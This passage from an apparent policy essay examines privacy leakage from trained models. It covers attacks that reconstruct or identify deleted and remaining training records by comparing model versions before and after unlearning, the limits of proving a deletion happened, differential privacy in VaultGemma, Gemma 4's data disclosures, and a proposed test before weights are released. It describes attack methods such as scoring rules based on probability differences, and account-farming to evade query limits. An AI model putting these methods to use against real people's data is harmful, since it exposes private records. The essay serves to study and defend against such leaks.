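The matrix C describes how the attributes vary together, and the attacker can estimate it from public data about similar people. The factor a is a single unknown number, which the attacker works out using an attribute that equals 1 for everyone. Models of this kind usually include one. The attack produced a nearly perfect copy of the deleted record. Membership tests on a single such model had done little better than chance, so a person whose record was fairly safe could expose it by asking for its deletion.

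The attack also works on a linear layer trained on top of a fixed embedding model. In that case, it recovers the deleted person's embedding, which the attacker can then try to invert. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) found that when a model classifies by finding the most similar training record, comparing its answers before and after the deletion can reveal the entire deleted record.

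With language models the attacker compares probabilities. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, start from the beginning of a deleted passage and score each possible next word by

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the word, and w sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose the old model gives "asthma" 40% and "diabetes" 30% as the next word in a patient's record, and the new model gives them 50% and 10%. Both models prefer "asthma". With w = 2, the scores are proportional to 0.32 for "asthma" and 0.90 for "diabetes", because the probability of "diabetes" fell so sharply when the record went.

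Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a text collection, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the collection deleted. They gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attacker reproduced the rest exactly. On a benchmark called MUSE, the success rate for the smaller model rose from 10.1% when the attacker had only the version trained on the full collection to 22.4% when the attacker had both versions. For the larger model it rose only from 38.4% to 43.8%, so most of what the attacker recovered was already available from the old version.

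How often attackers have both versions of a model is debatable. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a new model normally overwrites the old one, so attackers can rarely query both. But anyone who downloaded open weights may have kept them, and a user of a paid service may have saved its earlier answers. The person who requests a deletion also knows when to query the service to compare its answers before and after.

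### The people who stay

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, show how such a requester could investigate other people. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker computes the change in the model's confidence:

Δ = p_new(y | x) − p_old(y | x)

The model's confidence usually stays steady for pictures that remain in the training data, because the model has memorised them, and changes more for pictures it never trained on. A small change therefore suggests that a picture is in the training data.

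Retraining doesn't prevent this kind of attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to sort pictures into removed, remaining and never used, based on the two models' answers. When the affected parts of a sharded model had been retrained, the classifier was still right 95.6% of the time on one collection of small pictures.

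Fu and colleagues also report that the remaining records became easier to identify as members of the training set from the new model alone. On CIFAR-10, an existing test identified 80.3% of them before a deletion and 90.9% after retraining. These figures don't include false positives, so part of the rise could come from the test classifying more pictures as members in general.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that removing one person's data can expose another person. The researchers used about 200,000 trained models to find the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, out of 50,000, that were easiest to identify as training data. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the likelihood-ratio attack found 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of the other 45,000. After the researchers removed the 5,000 and retrained, the average risk was lower, but the attack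 found 0.6% of those same 45,000, about six times as many as before.

Removing 5,000 random pictures had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The researchers suggest that unusual records stand out less when even more unusual ones are present. If two patients in a hospital's data have the same rare disease and one patient's scans are deleted, the model has only the other's scans to learn the disease from. People who hear they are at high risk may also be the most likely to ask for deletion, which is the situation the experiment imitates.

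Differential privacy limits all of these attacks. Fu and colleagues found that it weakened their attack but made the model less accurate. They got a better balance between privacy and accuracy from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but dropout has no proven limit on how much an attack can reveal.

### Proving that a deletion happened

A customer can check that a bank has revoked her template by trying to log in with it, but someone who has asked a developer to remove her data from a trained model has no comparable test. Thudi and colleagues argue that the model's weights alone can never prove that the data was removed.

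At each step of training, the developer averages the changes to the model's weights computed from a small batch of examples. If three examples give changes of 2, 4 and 6 to a weight, the average is 4. Three other examples that give 3, 4 and 5 have the same average. Thudi and colleagues argue that a dishonest developer can therefore take the record of the original training, replace every batch that contained the woman's photographs with one that has nearly the same effect, and present the result as the record of a training run that never used them, all without changing the model's weights. They found such replacements for standard models and datasets.

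Weights can reveal something about a person even if the same weights could have arisen without her. Here the developer chose the replacements to reproduce the effect of her photographs, so the weights still carry that effect. Training without her photographs or replacements chosen to mimic them would probably have produced different weights. The definitions of unlearning and differential privacy therefore concern the whole procedure, not one set of weights.

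Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only show that it followed a suitable procedure. An outside auditor could inspect the code and the data. A developer could also keep a proof of learning, a log of intermediate weights, batches and settings that lets the auditor rerun selected steps. The auditor has to accept small differences in the results because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and forged batches can produce results that fall within that margin. Thudi and colleagues see more promise in verifiable computation, which uses cryptography to prove that a particular program ran on particular data. Even that would not show whether the data contained another copy of the woman's photograph under a different file name.

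Tests on planted records avoid some of these difficulties. An auditor adds marked records to the training data, asks for a random half to be deleted, and checks whether the final model responds differently to the two halves. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a similar audit, which can expose a faulty method. But they also cite evidence that a dishonest provider can cheat some tests that use planted records, for instance by giving the marked records special treatment.

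A planted record also provides little information about a particular person. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests a model before release, finds no significant leakage, and later receives one person's request for erasure. The earlier test can't show whether the model leaks that person's data, and the company can't run a new comparison if it has deleted its training data.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

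| Part of revocation | For a template | For a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the old version | The system rejects the old template | The developer can replace the model on its own servers |
| Issue a new version | A new key changes one customer's template | New weights, shared by everyone in the data |
| Keep the two unlinkable | Depends on the scheme and on keeping keys secret | Comparing two versions can reveal who left |
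| Leave the old version useless | The stolen copy no longer gives access, but may still reveal the face | Old copies keep working |

Removing a person from a model is most like revoking a template when the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can retrain the model without that person's data, switch every user to the new version and destroy the old one, much as a bank replaces a template. It can also remove people in batches, so that the difference between two versions doesn't come from one person's data alone.

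The comparison with revoking a template fails mainly because a model's weights have no separate key for each person. Changing one customer's key replaces that customer's template and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Training mixes everyone's contributions, so removing one person means issuing new weights to all users, and those weights can expose the person who was removed or the people who remain. The nearest equivalent to a key is a separate component for each person. If a developer adapts a speech model to one customer's voice with a small set of extra weights, it can delete those weights and leave the shared model unchanged. Sharding partly separates people's contributions by training separate models on different parts of the data, but the more finely a developer divides the data, the less the models learn from what people have in common.

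The other difficulty is that anyone with an old copy of a model can still run it, whereas a thief with a revoked template can't use it at the bank because the bank's system will reject it. Deletion therefore protects a person only against people who have only the new version. A stolen template can also still reveal a face after the bank revokes it, unless the bank made it irreversible before the theft. Model weights likewise need protection, such as differential privacy during training, before anyone outside obtains a copy.

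## What the evidence asks of a decision to release weights

Suppose a company has trained a model on its customers' records and wants other businesses to use it. The company can send them the weights, or keep the weights and answer their queries over the internet. The weights contain the same traces of customers either way, but the choice affects who can look for those traces, how hard they can try, and what the company can still do if someone finds them.

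### Weights and query services

| | Published weights | Weights sent to a partner | Query service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Anyone | The partner and anyone who gets the partner's copy | Anyone with an account |
| How often | Without limit | Without limit | Up to a limit per account |
| With what access | The weights, full outputs and further training | The same | Only the answers the provider returns |
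| What the developer can withdraw | Nothing | Nothing it can verify | Future access, but not past answers |

For membership tests, the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the best-established tests use only a model's outputs. They cite a theoretical result that, for an idealised form of training, the best possible test needs only the model's loss on a record and the loss expected on that record from models trained without it. A service that returns exact probabilities can therefore reveal nearly as much about membership as the weights would. If the service returns only labels, an attacker needs more queries, but some attacks still work.

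Access to the weights helps more with other attacks. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, run it without the provider's filters, or try to reconstruct training records directly from the parameters.

Query limits also protect less than they appear to, because they apply to each account and one attacker can open many. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that campaigns to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A privacy test that assumes a single user's limit could greatly underestimate what an attacker with many accounts would learn.

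The main advantage of a service is that if a researcher publishes a better attack, the provider can tighten the limits, retrain the model or shut the service down. Attackers can still apply the new attack to answers they saved, but they can't collect more.

### A release that nobody can recall

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a holder assessing whether data is anonymous must consider reasonably foreseeable technological developments. If identification later becomes likely enough to matter, the data counts as personal again. If this happened with published weights, their legal status would change, but thousands of copies would still exist. Unlearning would not help, because it affects only people who install the new version.

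The developer can't assume that recipients lack the skill or the interest to attack. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner can't use a re-identification technique itself but can easily hire someone who can, so the technique must still be considered. The EDPB also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to demonstrate and may change.

It is less clear how to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer can test with an attacker stronger than any it expects, such as one who knows every training record except the target's. If a good attack fails even with that knowledge, attackers who know less should also fail. But a better method could still succeed. A formal guarantee such as differential privacy covers both better-informed attackers and better methods, which makes it the natural protection for a release that nobody can withdraw.

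### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence that a model does not expose people. Formal evidence is a proof that leakage stays below a limit. Empirical evidence comes from attacking the model. Indirect evidence, such as a description of how the developer trained the model, supports a judgement about leakage without measuring it.

Their paper raises seven questions that the EDPB's draft leaves open:

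- How should testers establish and document what a re-identification test can detect, its bias and its uncertainty?
- What does a result averaged over many records show about one person?
- If data is anonymous for the people working inside a secure environment, how should a reviewer assess a model that leaves it?
- Does the comparison with and without a person's data apply to a model's weights or to its answers?
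- How should a developer allow for future attacks when it cannot withdraw a release?
- Under what conditions is differential privacy enough to meet the no-inference criterion?
- When is indirect evidence enough?

One example is a hospital that wants to publish a simple statistical model with a handful of coefficients, fitted to several thousand patients. The model performs almost equally well on those patients and on new ones. These averages could still hide a few patients whose data the model exposes, but the hospital has a good case for publishing because a few coefficients can hold little detail about individuals. A developer can't make that argument for a model with billions of weights.

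### What a failed test can miss

Suppose a tester applies a membership test to 1,000 training records, and the test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Even if the model leaks nothing, the tester should expect one flag. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. A tester who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

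If the model badly exposes two people and the test always flags them, the tester still needs at least two false flags to reach four, which has a probability of 26%. About three times in four, the tester would report no significant leakage. The chance of detecting the leakage rises to 63% with three exposed people and reaches 100% only with four.

Real tests don't catch everyone who is exposed. If this one catches half of them, 12 people must be exposed before the tester has a 95% chance of noticing. If it catches a tenth, the number rises to 67.

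Testing more records makes it possible to detect a smaller share of exposed people, but the number needed for reliable detection rises. Brännvall and colleagues also treat the exposed people as a random share of all the records. If the test catches every one of them, it can reliably detect a share as small as 0.67% among 1,000 records and 0.036% among 100,000. That is about seven people in the smaller test and 36 in the larger one, because the number of false flags grows too. The number of people matters because the legal standard protects each person, however large the dataset.

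The tester also has to report the uncertainty of a result. Even if the tester sees exactly one flag, the number expected by chance, the 95% upper limit is 3.7 exposed people per thousand, or more if the test misses some of them.

An average can also obscure how exposed some people are. Suppose a test identifies an average of 4% of 10,000 training records. It might identify the same 400 people every time, or it might have a 4% chance of identifying each person. The average is the same, but in the first case 400 people have almost no protection. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr that came close to the first case. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 4% of the whole dataset, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

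The attack may also be too weak to reveal all the leakage. Brännvall and colleagues used 64 reference models to attack an image classifier and found 12.9% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight reference models, the same attack found 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how they estimated the spread of the scores. Someone who ran only the weakest version would have found about a fifth as many records as the strongest version did.

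### Treating a test as a measuring instrument

Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate re-identification methods before developers use them as evidence about real models, just as a laboratory that tests drinking water first has to show what its method can detect. Testers would try each method on cases where they know the leakage, and work out how much it can detect, whether it is biased and how much its results vary.

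Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets, was itself tested by copying a known fraction of real records into a release and checking whether the reported risk rose with that fraction. For one of the tool's three attacks, the risk did not rise on two of the datasets. Without this check, a user might have mistaken the attack's failure for evidence that the data was safe.

Test cases with known answers are harder to build for trained models. A tester can plant records in the training data and see how many an attack finds, but this assumes that exposed records of real people resemble the planted ones. A method that works on one model may also fail on another with different data or training settings. Planting records in the training data of the model the developer intends to release avoids the second problem but not the first.

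Brännvall and colleagues also describe decision rules that regulators use for other measurements. Under one rule, the developer would compare the upper end of the uncertainty range with the permitted limit. If the limit were one exposed person per thousand, a result of one flag among 1,000 records would fail, because the range extends to 3.7 per thousand. Some safe models fail under this rule, but a developer can't pass simply by running a small test.

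The tester should choose the attacks and thresholds before testing, because trying several and reporting the best result makes the model more likely to pass by luck. The tester should also be independent of whoever decides on the release. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB asks authorities to check who tested a model, when, how and how extensively, but does not require anyone to state what the test could have missed.

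### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma is the clearest example of an openly released language model with a formal privacy guarantee. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training the one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one.

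Suppose one sequence contains a woman's random nine-digit customer number. An attacker who uses a model trained without that sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. With the sequence included, the guarantee limits the chance to

e² × 10⁻⁹ + δ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

or 7.5 in a billion. But the guarantee counts repeated sequences separately, and the developers allowed up to seven copies of a document. With seven copies the limit is about 0.12%, and if the number occurs in ten sequences it is about 49%. The real chance is probably much lower, since these limits allow for the worst algorithm with the same ε and δ, but the stated guarantee no longer rules such a leak out.

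Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post of the same name, acknowledge that the model essentially can't supply a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together where developers know which data belongs to whom. This is rarely possible with web text, but a hospital or a phone company could do it.

The developers also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact copies. By the usual statistical rule, finding none in a million trials puts an upper limit of about three per million on the rate of copying. The training data would fill nearly 13 billion sequences, so if the sample was representative, the test could have missed up to about 38,000 that the model would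 reproduce. The proof matters because it covers every sequence, including those that nobody tested.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3 1B (a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy) and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
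| Continuing a description (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 by only three points on a test of social reasoning. Sinha and McKenna estimate that private training set the model back about five years overall. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured its factual accuracy at 39.5% on science topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, and found smaller gaps on two other sets of topics. Privacy may not explain all of these differences, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

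Some of the same developers have since worked on fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for fine-tuning models with differential privacy and auditing the result. A hospital could use these tools to protect its own letters, but, as Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn, private fine-tuning does not protect people in the original training data.

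### What Google disclosed about Gemma 4

Most developers rely on less demanding measures. In April 2026 Google released the weights of Gemma 4, a family of models with up to 31 billion parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) states that the team filtered the training data to remove "certain personal information" and to reduce the risk that the models recite it. The team also removed duplicates from the data for the later stage that turns the models into assistants.

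These steps address causes of leakage, especially repetition. But "certain personal information" could mean anything from identity card numbers to every private address, and an outsider can't judge a filter without knowing what it is meant to remove and how much it misses.

EU rules now require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 lists deduplication, quality filtering and safety filtering. It does not mention removing personal details or testing for memorisation, and the official form has no separate field for either. According to its section on user data, Google trains AI models on data such as chats with its Gemini apps, with consent where the law requires it. People may tell a chatbot things they would never put on a website, so details about filtering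 would be most useful for this data.

In its independent evaluation, *Gemma 4* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave Google's summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, mainly because it contained general descriptions where the form called for specifics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was among the subjects AI companies as a group disclosed least about, although developers of open models scored above average overall.

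### A proposed release test

A more demanding test for weights could be modelled on the standards for biometric templates, ISO/IEC 24745 and ISO/IEC 30136. The version sketched here is a new, untested proposal and is not part of either standard.

Full disclosure, the strictest assumption in template testing, is the normal situation for published weights because they have no secret key. The tester, acting as the attacker, should therefore have the weights, the training code, any earlier public versions and all the training records except the target's, and should be free to fine-tune the model.

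The developer should report irreversibility and linkage separately, because a model can pass tests of one and fail tests of the other. Someone might be able to tell that a man was in a face model's training data without being able to reconstruct his photograph. A language model might print a woman's telephone number even though membership tests on the model do no better than chance.

To test irreversibility in a language model, the developer would plant records of invented people in the training data, as Wei and colleagues did, each with a random number for the tester to try to recover. Some records would appear once and others many times. If the tester recovered none of 30,000 numbers that each appeared once, the 95% upper limit on the recovery rate for such records would be one in 10,000. At 130 tokens each, these records would add about four million tokens, a tiny part of a dataset of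 trillions. Among a million real people, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 people. Planted records can therefore reveal a serious problem, but only a formal guarantee covering all of a person's data could show that everyone is safe.

Linkage would mean connecting a known person with the training data, or comparing two published versions of the model to find out whose data the developer removed. The tester should use photographs or texts that were in the training data and others that were not. The results should include the share of people found at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, with separate figures for people with unusually many or unusually rare records. They should also include the smallest leak the test could have detected.

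Weights have no equivalent of renewability, so the developer should publish a plan instead. The plan would set out who tracks new attacks, what result would make the developer stop distributing the model, and how the developer would warn the people affected and answer requests for erasure. After release, the developer could publish the list of planted people. Anyone could then test new attacks on the model without using real data, and the developer could delete the original records and still test the model.

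The developer could also start with a query service and invite outsiders to attack it, giving some of them controlled access to the weights. If they found a serious leak, the developer could retrain the model before publishing the weights. A model that failed this testing could remain available only as a query service, with tighter limits.

### Objections

The strongest membership tests are expensive because they need many reference models, and few developers could afford to train even one extra copy of a very large model. Planted records are cheaper because they need only the training run the developer is already paying for, but they give less precise limits. Brännvall and colleagues propose testing in stages, with attacks only where the documentation and simple checks leave doubt. The hospital with a handful of coefficients would then not need to run attacks. The accuracy lost to differential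 privacy is harder to avoid than the expense of testing, and few developers would accept a loss as large as VaultGemma's in a general-purpose model.

Open weights also have large benefits. The Gemma Team argues that openness spreads the benefits of AI across society. Researchers can adapt and check open models without asking the developer's permission, and much of what is known about memorisation comes from models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published the weights and the training data. A rule that stopped most releases would make leaks harder to discover. This argument for release is strong for models trained on public text, but much weaker for a model trained on patients' records, because researchers could examine that model inside a secure environment.

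The third objection is that the measured risk is low. Several membership tests on language models did no better than chance, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues found that memorisation declined over successive Gemma models, even without differential privacy. Brännvall and colleagues cite a review by Jebreel and others that set five conditions for a realistic membership attack, such as working on a model that isn't overfitted. None of the attacks it reviewed met all five.

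The risk is probably low for most people whose details appear once in a huge collection of web text. It is much higher for the few whose details appear dozens of times. Before training, a developer can count how often each telephone number or email address occurs and remove the private ones that recur most. This takes far fewer resources than differential privacy and does not make the whole model less accurate.
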